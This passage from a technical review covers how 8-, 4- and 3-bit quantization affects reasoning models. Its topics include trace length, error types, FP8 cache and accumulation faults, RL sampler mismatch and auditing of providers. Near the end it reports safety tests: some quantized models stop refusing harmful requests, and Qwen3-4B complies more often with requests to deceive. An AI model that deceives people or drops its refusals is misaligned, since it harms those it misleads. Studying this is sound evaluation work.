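| | 8-bit, nearest rounding | 21,398 | 12.7% | 56.1% |

With nearest rounding, Qwen-3.5's average answer grew by 55% and Nemotron-H's by 149%. The counts imply that answers that finished before the limit also grew, from about 24,800 to 33,000 tokens in Qwen-3.5 and from about 11,400 to 19,000 in Nemotron-H.

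Storing a recurrent state in 8 bits can therefore make reasoning much longer, and "INT8 state" is an incomplete description without the rounding rule.

### Token inflation at three and four bits

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, propose a measure for the growth of reasoning traces, which they call token inflation. For a given set of problems,

I = (L_q − L_ref) / L_ref × 100%

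where L_q is the average number of tokens in the quantized model's traces and L_ref the average in the BF16 model's. A trace that grows from 10,000 tokens to 12,000 has an inflation of 20%.

They tested two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, on six benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. They rounded only the weights and left activations and cache at 16 bits. Round-to-nearest is plain rounding, and the other methods add corrections to reduce the damage. The table shows the average token inflation across the six benchmarks and the change in average accuracy, in points.

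| Weights | Method | Qwen3-4B: length | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B: length | Qwen3-30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT4 | Round-to-nearest | +42.5% | −11.3 | +43.0% | +0.8 |
| INT4 | AWQ | +8.2% | +0.7 | +14.4% | −0.7 |
| INT4 | GPTQ | +12.0% | −0.9 | +3.7% | −0.2 |
| INT4 | HQQ | +6.0% | −1.8 | +3.9% | +2.5 |
| INT4 | ParoQuant | +4.7% | +0.4 | not run | not run |
| INT3 | AWQ | +276.1% | −26.8 | +32.8% | −6.4 |
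| INT3 | GPTQ | +48.7% | −5.4 | +19.0% | −0.1 |
| INT3 | HQQ | +292.1% | −17.0 | +60.1% | −10.4 |
| INT3 | ParoQuant | +24.5% | −6.1 | not run | not run |

At 4 bits, the methods with corrections kept inflation in trace length between about 4% and 14%. At 3 bits it was larger, especially in the smaller model. One benchmark, the MBPP set of programming problems, raised the most extreme averages considerably. With 3-bit AWQ, Qwen3-4B's traces on MBPP grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609, while its accuracy there fell from 92% to 41%. Without MBPP, that version's average inflation would be 140% instead of 276%.

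Lian and colleagues also ran the models as agents that call software tools over several turns. With 4-bit GPTQ weights, Qwen3-4B generated 13.3% more reasoning tokens and Qwen3-30B 2.6% more. The number of tool calls hardly changed, so the extra tokens came from longer reasoning around each call.

These measurements are fairly rough. Lian and colleagues used 100 questions from each benchmark, or 30 for AIME, and generated answers at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy runs of the same model can still differ, so small changes at 4 bits may be noise. For example, AWQ shortened Qwen3-4B's traces by 7.0% on GPQA-Diamond but lengthened them by 7.2% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks. Greedy decoding may also exaggerate how much quantization lengthens traces, because a model that starts repeating itself has no randomness to break the loop. Most importantly for 8-bit inference, they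 tested no 8-bit versions.

Liu and colleagues found no increase in output length in quantized models that lost little accuracy, but longer outputs with 3-bit weights and at W4A4KV4, particularly in the 1.5B model. The broader claim in their abstract, that "quantized models do not exhibit increased output lengths", seems to contradict the results above.

The measurements by Lotfi and colleagues are consistent with both papers. Three-bit weights lengthened the 1.5B model's average trace by 34% with GPTQ and 149% with AWQ, but lengthened QwQ-32B's by only 3% and 6%. With 4-bit weights, the changes ranged from −4% to +16% across five models. Most of the apparent disagreement about length therefore comes from differences in bit width, method and model size.

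The calibration text also affects trace length and accuracy. When Lian and colleagues calibrated 3-bit GPTQ on mathematical reasoning traces instead of encyclopedia text, Qwen3-4B's average trace fell from about 30,000 tokens to 12,000, and its accuracy rose from 28% to 65%. This could help explain why AWQ did so much worse than GPTQ in Lotfi's 1.5B model, since her team calibrated GPTQ on mathematical reasoning and AWQ on general text. Quantization-aware training did better in Lian's tests, with 68% accuracy at 9,500 tokens, compared with 73% at 8,500 for BF16.

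### What longer traces cost

If quantization makes each token g times faster to generate but increases the number of tokens by a fraction I, the time for one answer changes by a factor of

(1 + I) / g

If a quantized model generates tokens 1.3 times as fast as the original and uses the same number of them, an answer takes 23% less time. If it uses 14.4% more tokens, the figure for Qwen3-30B with 4-bit AWQ weights, the time saving falls to 12%. The saving disappears at 30% more tokens, and at 43% more, the figure for plain 4-bit rounding, the quantized model takes 10% longer than the original.

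Lian and colleagues observed a case of this when running BBH on Qwen3-4B. The run took 285 seconds in BF16 and 292 seconds with 4-bit weights, although a common 4-bit routine generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast in a separate speed test. Longer traces could explain the difference. If traces were 27.8% longer, as they were with 4-bit GPTQ on BBH, and tokens were generated 1.25 times as fast, the run would take 291 seconds.

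Longer answers can cause more delay on a busy server, because they also occupy memory and a processing slot for longer while other requests wait. Lian and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3-30B on an H100 with 64 requests at a time, setting the trace lengths themselves. Making the traces 10% longer cut throughput by about 15%, from 0.055 to 0.047 requests per second. The slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for the first visible word of an answer, up from 1,050 seconds. These figures apply only to that setup, because how steeply waiting times rise depends on how full the server is.

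At 8 bits, the changes in reasoning length are too small to matter much, except when a recurrent state is rounded to nearest. The largest average increase that Lotfi and colleagues measured, 2.2%, would reduce a 14.9% gain in throughput to about 12%. With nearest rounding of its recurrent state, Qwen-3.5 would need to generate tokens 1.55 times as fast to break even.

### Kinds of failure

A reasoning model can fail because it follows a bad plan or makes an arithmetic mistake. It can also find the right answer and then abandon it, get stuck in a loop, or run out of tokens before it answers. These failures overlap, since a model stuck in a loop usually also runs out of tokens.

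Lotfi and colleagues classified the wrong answers that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave on MATH-500. They labelled some by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until it agreed with the human labels more than 95% of the time, and then had it label the rest. They used four categories: correct answers that the model abandoned (which they call overthinking), logical errors, arithmetic errors, and everything else, including formatting and invented conditions.

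| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens | Wrong answers | Abandoned correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,156 | 72 | 19 (26%) |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,813 | 142 | 39 (27%) |
| W4A4KV4, FlatQuant | 66.4% | 8,041 | 168 | 64 (38%) |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,444 | 265 | 139 (52%) |

With 3-bit AWQ, abandoned answers rose more than sevenfold and became the most common kind of error. In one example, the model was asked for the largest eight-digit binary number, written in base 10. It correctly found 255, then repeatedly reconsidered the meaning of "eight-digit" and never finished. With 3-bit GPTQ, errors of both sorts roughly doubled, so abandoned answers made up almost the same share of errors as with BF16. Quantizing weights to 3 bits therefore doesn't always shift errors towards abandoned answers.

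The category is also broad, because GPT-5 was instructed to choose it whenever the correct answer appeared anywhere in the trace but was not the final answer. This includes traces that hit the token limit while the model was still checking a correct result. It could also include traces that listed the right number among several guesses, which long traces are more likely to do.

According to a web summary of *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, logical and arithmetic errors stayed roughly flat. But wrong answers other than abandoned ones rose from 53 in BF16 to 126 with 3-bit AWQ. If logical and arithmetic errors barely changed, most of that increase must be in the group for formatting and all other errors, which is too broad to show much about what went wrong.

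Lotfi and colleagues did none of this error analysis at 8 bits. At W8A8KV8, the same model gave 76 wrong answers on MATH-500, only four more than in BF16, so there was hardly any increase to explain, though the mix of errors could still have changed.

One earlier classification of errors does include an 8-bit version. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, had GPT-4o sort mistakes on competition mathematics into seven types. They report that SmoothQuant at W8A8 led to noticeably more omitted steps, and suggest that less precise activations make it harder for a model to retain intermediate results. But they tested two ordinary Llama models, which solved 5.6% and 7.7% of the problems at 16 bits and 5.3% and 6.9% at 8 bits. With accuracy this low, the models' errors are a poor guide to how a capable reasoning model fails.

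Looping is the only kind of failure that has been counted directly in an 8-bit reasoning model. The openPangu researchers counted HumanEval answers that ended by repeating the same phrase until generation stopped. In slow-thinking mode, the 1B model looped on 56 of the 164 problems (34.15%) in FP16. INT8 reduced this to 36 problems, a drop of 12.2 percentage points. The 7B model looped on fewer than 2.5% of problems at either precision.

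It is unclear why INT8 would reduce looping. Rounding may have changed the model's computations just enough to keep some answers from entering a loop. The reduction occurred in one small model already prone to loops, so it does not show that INT8 reduces looping in general.

Fewer loops also barely improved accuracy. In the study, looping answers were correct 18.24% of the time and other answers 87.39%. If looping caused that difference, 20 fewer loops should have produced about 14 more correct answers, but the INT8 model solved only two more problems. The 1B model probably tends to loop on problems that it can't solve anyway.

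Lian and colleagues measured a milder form of repetition in models with 3-bit weights. They split each trace into steps and counted a step as repeated if its meaning was very close to that of another step, according to a separate language model. With 3-bit GPTQ, both Qwen3 models wrote more steps on most MBPP problems, and on many of them a larger share of the steps were near-duplicates.

### Hesitation words

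To find out where quantization changes a model's reasoning, Lotfi and colleagues gave the same text to the BF16 and 3-bit AWQ versions of the 1.5B model and measured the KL divergence between their probabilities for each next token. They also calculated the entropy of the BF16 model's prediction, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many tokens are plausible.

The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.92, so the versions differed most where the original model was already uncertain. One would expect this if rounding mainly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities. The average divergence was highest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and lowest for digits, mathematical symbols and formatting.

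At high-entropy positions, where the model is uncertain about the next token, at least one hesitation word such as "Wait" was among the 20 most probable tokens two to four times as often as elsewhere. Lotfi and colleagues therefore suggest that rounding sometimes makes the model write "Wait" when it would otherwise have carried on, and so starts another round of checking.

The list of high-divergence tokens also contains many ordinary words, including "The", "in" and "have". Divergence shows only that the probabilities changed, not whether a hesitation word became more or less likely. The text that the models wrote is better evidence. In BF16, the 50 high-divergence tokens appeared 0.57 times as often as the 50 low-divergence ones, but with 3-bit AWQ they appeared 1.15 times as often. Longer traces could explain some of that shift, since a model that is stuck may write more words and fewer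 calculations.

Lotfi and colleagues then tested the explanation by making hesitation words less likely. At every step, they subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the scores of 50 chosen words:

z′(v) = z(v) − λ, for each word v on the list

A penalty of 1 cuts the odds of a listed word relative to any unlisted one to about 37% of their original value. The researchers tried eight values from 0.5 to 4. The penalty shortened traces by 12 to 23%, depending on its strength, and accuracy held steady or improved slightly, on average across five benchmarks and six quantized versions of the 1.5B model. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

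As another control, they penalized the 50 low-divergence tokens, which lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%. This control is less informative than it looks because those tokens include the end-of-reasoning and end-of-output markers, so the penalty made it harder for the model to stop.

The penalty also worked on unquantized models, shortening BF16 traces by 5.6 to 10.0% across five models at the best strength for each version. The table compares these reductions with those under W8A8KV8 for the four models that have both results.

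| Model | Shortening in BF16 | Shortening at W8A8KV8 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.2% | 11.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.0% | 7.8% |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 8.5% | 7.1% |

The penalty shortened traces by an average of 7.9% at 8 bits and 8.3% in BF16. If 8-bit rounding made models hesitate much more, the penalty should have shortened the 8-bit traces more, so the results give no sign of extra hesitation. The comparison is rough, because the researchers chose the best penalty strength separately for each version.

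They chose the best of the eight penalties by accuracy on the test problems themselves. This inflates the penalty's accuracy gains, such as the 3.4 points it added to the 14B model's average in BF16.

### Whether longer traces cause the errors

Across 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, Lotfi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.73 between the change in accuracy and the change in trace length. Models that lost more accuracy tended to show larger increases in length. Long traces might cause errors, but a model damaged by quantization might also write more because it fails to reach an answer quickly.

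Quantization can lengthen a model's output without reducing its accuracy, or reduce accuracy with little change in length. In Lian's tests, Qwen3-30B wrote 43% more tokens with plain 4-bit rounding than in BF16 and scored slightly higher. With 3-bit AWQ, R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B's score on AIME dropped from 44.4% to 12.2%, although its average trace there grew by less than 2%. With 8-bit nearest rounding of its state, Kimi-Linear lost 7.5 points and its answers became about 5% shorter.

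Lian and colleagues found that quantizing Qwen3-30B lengthened its reasoning more on problems that the BF16 model had solved than on those it had failed. They take this to mean that the quantized model has a valid route to the answer but needs more tokens to complete it. Selection could produce some of the same pattern. If a model's correct runs tend to be shorter, choosing problems that it solved in one run also favours runs that happened to be short, and a second run would tend to be longer even without quantization. Repeating the BF16 run would show how much of this pattern comes from selection.

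Lotfi's word penalty is stronger evidence, because it changes the traces directly. On MATH-500, it shortened the 3-bit AWQ model's average trace from 23,400 tokens to 12,900 and raised its accuracy from 47.0% to 61.2%. Abandoned answers fell from 139 to 58, while all other errors rose slightly, from 126 to 136. The penalty recovered 14.2 of the 38.6 points lost to quantization. Hesitation probably causes some of this model's errors, but most of the lost accuracy must have another source. The penalty changes what the model writes as well as how much, so the gain might not come from the shorter length itself.

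Liu and colleagues controlled length more directly, by stopping the reasoning early or by adding "wait" to make the model continue. Longer reasoning generally improved the accuracy of models with 3-bit and 4-bit weights, though less than it did for BF16 models, and very long reasoning reduced accuracy. They speculate that accumulated rounding errors limit the benefit, but they did not test this at 8 bits.

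Length does cause errors when a trace hits the token limit. In Qwen-3.5 with nearest rounding, the share of answers that reached the limit rose by 28.8 points and accuracy fell by 28.3, so unfinished answers could account for nearly all of the loss. In Nemotron-H the share rose by 22.6 points but accuracy fell by only 10.9, probably because the model would have got many of the newly unfinished problems wrong anyway. Letting the unfinished traces continue past the limit would show how many reach a correct answer.

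## Failures found in serving software and training runs

Eight-bit inference reduces most models' accuracy only slightly, but some combinations of model, chip and software have failed badly. In the best-documented cases, researchers found a cause and a fix that restored the model's scores, which is strong evidence for their explanation. These cases cannot show how common such failures are, because researchers look for causes where something has visibly gone wrong, and failures in systems that nobody checked are not counted.

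### Long sums on Hopper GPUs

Kübler and colleagues tested FP8 attention on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, using a needle-in-a-haystack task, in which the model must retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. With 128,000 tokens of text, accuracy was 91% in BF16 and 13% in FP8.

The fault lay in how the chip adds. For each new token, attention computes a weighted sum of the stored values,

o = Σᵢ pᵢ · vᵢ

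where vᵢ is the value stored for token i and pᵢ is the attention weight on it. The sum has one term for every token in the context, so here it had about 128,000 terms. NVIDIA's documentation describes Hopper's FP8 units as adding in 32 bits, but in practice the running total keeps fewer digits.

A floating-point total has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between the values it can hold widen as it grows. Suppose the total keeps 13 binary digits after the leading 1. Between 1 and 2, those gaps are 1/8192, or about 0.00012. If the total is 1 and the next term is 0.0001, the exact sum is 1.0001, which the chip truncates to 1. Adding ten thousand such terms should bring the total to 2, but it stays at 1 because each term is lost in the same way.

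Cutting digits off does more damage than rounding to the nearest value, because cutting always moves the total towards zero, while rounding errors go in both directions and partly cancel. Zhang found the same behaviour in a routine that converts a 4-bit cache to 16 bits before the arithmetic. The relative error grew to 2% over thousands of tokens, and tests on random data revealed it only when a single sum was that long.

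The repair by Kübler and colleagues, two-level accumulation, keeps the chip's own total small. The chip adds up one block of terms, adds the result to a true 32-bit total, and starts the next block from zero. In the example, a block of 100 terms only reaches about 0.01, where the steps are about 0.000001, so each addition loses at most 1% of a term. Adding the 100 block results to the 32-bit total introduces almost no error. With this change, FP8 accuracy on the retrieval task rose to 89%.

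Two-level accumulation uses more of the chip's registers, its fastest storage, which slows the reading of long prompts. The slowdown is largest in models with wide attention heads. In gemma-4-E2B, whose heads are 256 numbers wide, the part of the prompt-reading time that grows with the square of the prompt's length was about 1.6 times as large in FP8 as in BF16. Operators can turn the repair off to regain speed, but Kübler and colleagues advise extensive accuracy tests first. NVIDIA's newer B200 chips do not need the repair.

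DeepSeek had already encountered this weakness of Hopper chips when it trained its V3 model. vLLM had still offered FP8 caching for some time before these tests, presumably because short benchmarks do not expose the fault. Every token adds a term to the sum, so a reasoning trace lengthens it just as a long prompt does. But traces on the usual benchmarks are mostly well under 128,000 tokens, and Kübler and colleagues did not report how the unrepaired software affected these traces.

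### A constant bias in the keys

An FP8 cache can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy at ordinary lengths. Zhang tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, on MATH-500. The model averaged 71.2% over five runs with a BF16 cache and scored 1.6% in one run with an FP8 cache. Its perplexity rose from 6.27 to 231, and vLLM gave no error message.

Some reasoning models built on the same family also collapsed. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy with only the cache in FP8. Each figure comes from a single run on the first 200 problems, or on all 500 for the Llama model. For the first three models, the BF16 figures come from a separate set of runs.

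| Model | BF16 cache | FP8 cache | FP8 cache, layer 0 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.5% | 1.5% | 72.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 0.5% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.0% | 73.0% | not reported |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 68.4% | 67.0% | 68.8% |

The Llama model is a useful control. DeepSeek trained it on R1's traces, as it did the Qwen models, so training on long reasoning cannot by itself be the cause. The base models differ in how they compute keys. Models in the Qwen2 family, which includes Qwen2.5, compute the key for token t as

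kₜ = W · xₜ + b

where xₜ holds the token's activations, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias that is the same for every token. Llama models have no b. In some channels of the Qwen models, b is much larger than the part that depends on the token. The average key makes up 98% of the length of the keys in layer 0, the first layer, of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In its other layers, the share is 40 to 83%.

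FP8 represents small differences between large numbers poorly. Suppose one channel of the key is 103, 105 and 107 for three tokens. E4M3 values between 64 and 128 are 8 apart, so all three round to 104, which preserves their shared bias but loses the differences between them.

The model also rotates pairs of key channels by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some pairs rotate so slowly that the bias barely changes from one token to the next. To check that the bias was responsible, Zhang used only the model's weights to compute the bias's average after rotation. That average accounted for 99.7 to 100% of the squared size of layer 0's average key in the three Qwen2-family models examined.

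### Two repairs for the key bias

One repair subtracts the average key, μ, before rounding. It works because attention depends only on differences between scores. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score of token i for a query q is

q · kᵢ = q · μ + q · (kᵢ − μ)

The first term on the right is the same for every token. Call it c, and call the second term rᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

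pᵢ = e^(c + rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(c + rⱼ) = e^(rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(rⱼ)

The factor e^c appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The software can therefore subtract μ from every key without adding it back. In the example, subtracting 105 leaves −2, 0 and 2, which E4M3 stores exactly.

Subtraction alone did not repair every model. Zhang tried two fixed vectors derived from the bias, with all layers in FP8. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recovered fully, scoring 73.0% with one vector and 71.5% with the other. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached only 69.0% and 57.0%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B only 48.0% and 50.0%. A likely reason is that a fixed vector cannot match a bias that rotates with position. Subtracting the bias before the rotation removes it exactly, but the software must then add its effect back when computing the attention scores, because the rotated bias differs between tokens and no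 longer cancels.

The simpler repair is to leave layer 0's cache in BF16. This avoids rounding where the bias is most dominant and probably also prevents a large early error from passing through every later layer. In a model with 28 layers, it makes the FP8 cache 1/28 larger. Accuracy returned to roughly its BF16 level in all three models that had collapsed, although a second run of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 68.5%. Some damage may remain, since the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was still 7.33, compared with 6.27 in BF16. In November 2026, the vLLM option that exempts a layer crashed FlashAttention 3 on some models, and a fix was awaiting approval.

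Other groups have seen the same collapse. Zhang cites *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025), in which Qi Li, Junpan Wu and colleagues measured 4.33% on MATH-500 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with an E4M3 cache. They did not identify a cause. *Easy-Kuant* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, also traces the failure to the keys and keeps between one and four layers in BF16. But a key bias does not always cause a collapse. The 14B distillation was unaffected, and an FP8 cache raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by only 0.95%.

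Liu and colleagues had found no such collapse when they put the weights, activations and cache of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B into 8-bit integers. Their format may explain the difference. If 107 is the largest number in a group that shares one scale, INT8 stores 103, 105 and 107 as about 102.8, 105.3 and 107. They also knew about the bias, and describe a way to round the keys before the bias is added. Evidence that an INT8 cache is safe for a model therefore does not show that an FP8 cache is safe for it.

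### Sampling at 8 bits and learning at 16

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and a trainer makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more probable. *AIS* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the answers can take up to 70% of the total time. Developers therefore often use an FP8 copy of the model, called the sampler, to write the answers, and train the model itself in BF16. The trainer treats the answers as if the BF16 model had written them, although they came from the slightly different FP8 copy.

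The trainer can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each sample by

ρ = p / q

where p is the trainer's probability for the sampled token and q the sampler's. If a token has a probability of 0.30 in the trainer and 0.20 in the sampler, it turns up only two-thirds as often as it should, and a weight of 1.5 makes up for that.

The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, and this product can become extreme. If every token in a 10,000-token answer had a ratio of 1.001, the answer's weight would be about 22,000, and a single sample could dominate the update. Training software therefore usually weights each token separately and caps the weight at a constant C, a method called truncated importance sampling.

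Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain why even a small, constant mismatch can do harm. Each sampled token contributes an update to the model's weights. If the sampler and trainer were identical, and every possible next token earned the same reward, these updates would cancel on average. With an FP8 sampler, they leave a remainder. It moves the model towards its rounded copy at points that usually lead to a correct answer, and away from that copy at points that follow a mistake, regardless of which token was the better choice. A correction called score centering removes the remainder by subtracting the sampler's average update.

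Li and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. In one experiment, the sampler used FP8 for its weights, activations and KV cache. In a second, the sampler ran in BF16 but kept its original weights while the trainer's weights were updated, as can happen when sampling and training run in parallel. The model solved 8.2% of test problems before training and 46.5% after 40 steps with a matching BF16 sampler. The table shows its accuracy after 40 steps with each mismatched sampler, with three training runs per setting.

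| Correction | FP8 sampler | Outdated BF16 sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

FP8 sampling without correction cost about half of the gain from training, and score centering recovered all of it. Outdated weights did far more damage than FP8. A training run that combines the two can therefore collapse for reasons that have little to do with precision. Li and colleagues separate the causes by evaluating each token a third time, with the sampler's weights in the trainer's arithmetic:

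log p − log q = (log p − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

Here p_old is that third probability. The first bracket measures the effect of outdated weights, and the second measures the effect of precision and software.

### Adaptive importance sampling

Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed cap on the weights corrects too much at some stages of training and too little at others. Their method, adaptive importance sampling (AIS), uses the weight

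1 + α · (min(ρ, C) − 1)

The sample keeps its ordinary weight of 1 when α is 0 and gets the full truncated weight when α is 1. The trainer sets α for each batch. It raises α as the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities grows, up to a gap of 0.02. It lowers α when a few samples have most of the total weight or when the correction makes the updates much noisier.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B were trained with a BF16 trainer and a sampler that used FP8 weights and activations. The table shows three of the six reasoning tests.

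| Model | Sampler and correction | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | BF16 | 89.84% | 76.80% | 36.70% |
| | FP8, none | 87.65% | 75.80% | 26.81% |
| | FP8, truncated | 88.63% | 76.20% | 34.23% |
| | FP8, AIS | 89.99% | 77.00% | 43.33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | BF16 | 92.57% | 83.20% | 69.50% |
| | FP8, none | 90.22% | 71.00% | 60.00% |
| | FP8, truncated | 90.80% | 72.30% | 66.67% |
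| | FP8, AIS | 91.74% | 85.60% | 73.33% |

Without correction, FP8 sampling lowered scores in all 12 combinations of model and test, which is good evidence of real harm. The largest loss was 12.2 points on MATH-500, or 61 problems, which is too many for the test alone to explain.

The evidence that AIS improves on BF16 is weaker. AIS scored higher in 8 of the 12 combinations and was within one point of BF16 in the other four. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AIS does better because rounding noise helps the model explore unusual answers. But its 6.6-point lead on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B is a difference of only two problems. Zhou and colleagues also report no error bars, and they picked the best checkpoint from evaluations every 100 steps, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate.

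FP8 gave a modest speed gain on Qwen3-8B, making sampling 1.13 to 1.28 times as fast. The paper's headline figure of 2.76 times comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that generates text by filling in masked positions over several passes.

Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens during training, so their results provide little evidence about long traces. *FP8-RL* covers answers of up to 20,000 tokens, with FP8 weights and activations in the sampler. When the trainer made no correction, Qwen3-8B-Base ended with noticeably lower accuracy on AIME 2024 than the BF16 run. With ordinary truncated importance sampling and a fixed cap of C = 2, its accuracy followed the BF16 run closely.

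These papers disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. Zhou and colleagues found that, without correction, the effective sample size in LLaDA-8B, which measures how evenly the sample weights are spread, fell from above 95% of the actual number of samples to below 70%. Li and colleagues found that the part of the mismatch due to precision stayed roughly constant, but they trained for only 40 steps. *FP8-RL* reports that the divergence stayed stable in the 8B model but rose in a mixture-of-experts model. It also rose in the latter with a BF16 sampler, so FP8 was not the only cause.

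### A report that only the FP8 cache is dangerous

Verma concludes that FP8 weights are fine in reinforcement learning but that an FP8 KV cache is "poison". The evidence against the cache is Qwen3-14B's mean KL divergence of 7.61 per token, 152 times Verma's limit of 0.05 for a safe sampler.

The key bias cannot explain this result, because the Qwen3 design dropped that bias. Zhang measured a divergence of 0.0040, about 1,900 times smaller, for the closely related Qwen3-8B-Base with an FP8 cache. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which solved almost no problems after its collapse, had a divergence of only 3.86. Qwen3-32B's perplexity rose by just 0.59% with an FP8 cache. The addition fault on Hopper chips is also an unlikely cause, since Verma's prompts were short.

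The most likely explanation is still a fault in that setup or in the measurement. For example, the measurement might have compared two answers position by position after their text began to differ. Verma's test outline would avoid this because it scores the same text under both versions, but it omits the function that calculates the divergence. Scoring one fixed text with Qwen3-14B under both cache formats would be a way to check that takes little compute.

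Other training runs do not support Verma's ranking of the two. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes release runs with the opposite arrangement, in which the sampler had an FP8 cache and BF16 weights, with contexts of up to 131,072 tokens. In trial runs, the developers also put the sampler's weights in FP8. Training stayed stable, but the sampler and trainer differed more, and the developers did not want to risk that in a run lasting many days. *FP8-RL* describes training with an FP8 cache whose scales the software recalibrates at every step, and reports learning comparable to BF16. FP8 weights and activations clearly did harm in the uncorrected runs by Zhou and colleagues.

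### Differences between providers

There seems to be no published first-hand case in which someone traced a difference in answer quality between providers of the same open model to precision alone. Eight-bit inference is an obvious possible cause when one provider's answers are worse, but users usually cannot see which precision each provider runs.

Other faults can be mistaken for rounding errors. Zhang confirmed a bug in vLLM's code for UltraQuant, a 4-bit cache format. When a request with part of its text already in the cache ran alongside a longer new prompt, the software skipped the cached part and gave wrong answers without an error message. In a small test, a proposed fix raised the number of correct answers from zero to four out of four. Rounding did not cause the bug, but a user who compared this server with a 16-bit one would probably have blamed the 4-bit cache.

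Two servers with identical settings can also run different code. When an operator selects the FlashInfer attention software with an FP8 cache on Hopper, vLLM uses a faster routine only if it can reach an NVIDIA download server. Otherwise it switches to another routine without an error message. Li and colleagues note that, depending on the sampling settings, the log-probabilities a server reports may not match the distribution it sampled from, for instance when it draws only from the most probable tokens.

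*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to detect a provider that secretly swaps the advertised model for a cheaper one, such as a quantized version. It evaluates benchmark scores, log-probability comparisons and statistical tests on the output text. It also considers providers that swap the model for only some requests or try to evade benchmarks.

Benchmarks are a weak test for 8-bit inference, because detecting a one-point loss can take thousands of problems. A more sensitive test is to send a fixed text to the provider and to a copy of the model at known precision, then compare the log-probabilities of each token. Zhang found that a check of this kind catches the key-bias failure. The check misses the bug with cached text, which appears only when particular requests run together, and it is impossible if the provider does not return log-probabilities.

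*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the problem that honest providers also differ from one another. The method first adjusts the reference model's temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens:

p_T(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T)

The method chooses one value of T for the provider to account for general shifts caused by ordinary serving choices. It then counts the responses that still look very improbable and compares that count with results from a range of legitimate setups. False alarms stayed within the method's target on all 26 honest endpoints tested, which served models from two families. The method could detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time, using a few hundred requests that cost a few cents in total.

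This design suits users who want to know whether they are getting the right model, but not those who want to know its precision. If the legitimate setups include FP8 servers, an endpoint serving the right model in FP8 should pass.

Showing that precision caused a difference would take a more controlled comparison. An auditor could run the open weights at 8 and 16 bits with the same software, prompt template, sampling settings and token limit, and check which version's log-probabilities match the provider's. The provider could find out more directly by changing only the precision on one of its own servers and repeating the requests. Cai and colleagues also discuss trusted execution environments, secure hardware that could prove which model is running, but providers would have to adopt it. Repeating such checks on a random sample of endpoints would give the first real estimate of how often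 8-bit serving goes wrong.

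## Safety tests of models with quantized weights

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. To test whether quantization changes this behaviour, researchers give the original and quantized versions the same harmful prompts and label the replies, usually with another language model. The main measure is the harmful compliance rate, the share of replies that provide what the prompt asked for. Other tests cover deception, truthfulness, social bias and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

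In 2024, Hong and colleagues tested compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness and, according to Abbas and colleagues, found moderate quantization largely harmless. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that in Hong's tests, Llama 2 models at 4 bits or more kept or improved their fairness scores. Later studies found that some 4-bit models no longer refuse most of the requests they refused before quantization, while the changes at 8 bits have mostly been small.

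### Deception and refusal in Qwen3

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B and gave each version 300 items from each of four tests. DeceptionBench contains requests to deceive someone, often in morally grey situations, and SORRY-Bench contains more clearly unsafe requests. InFoBench and WildChat measure how well the model handles harmless instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the replies.

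| Test | BF16 | INT8 | AWQ (4-bit) | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, deceptive compliance | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
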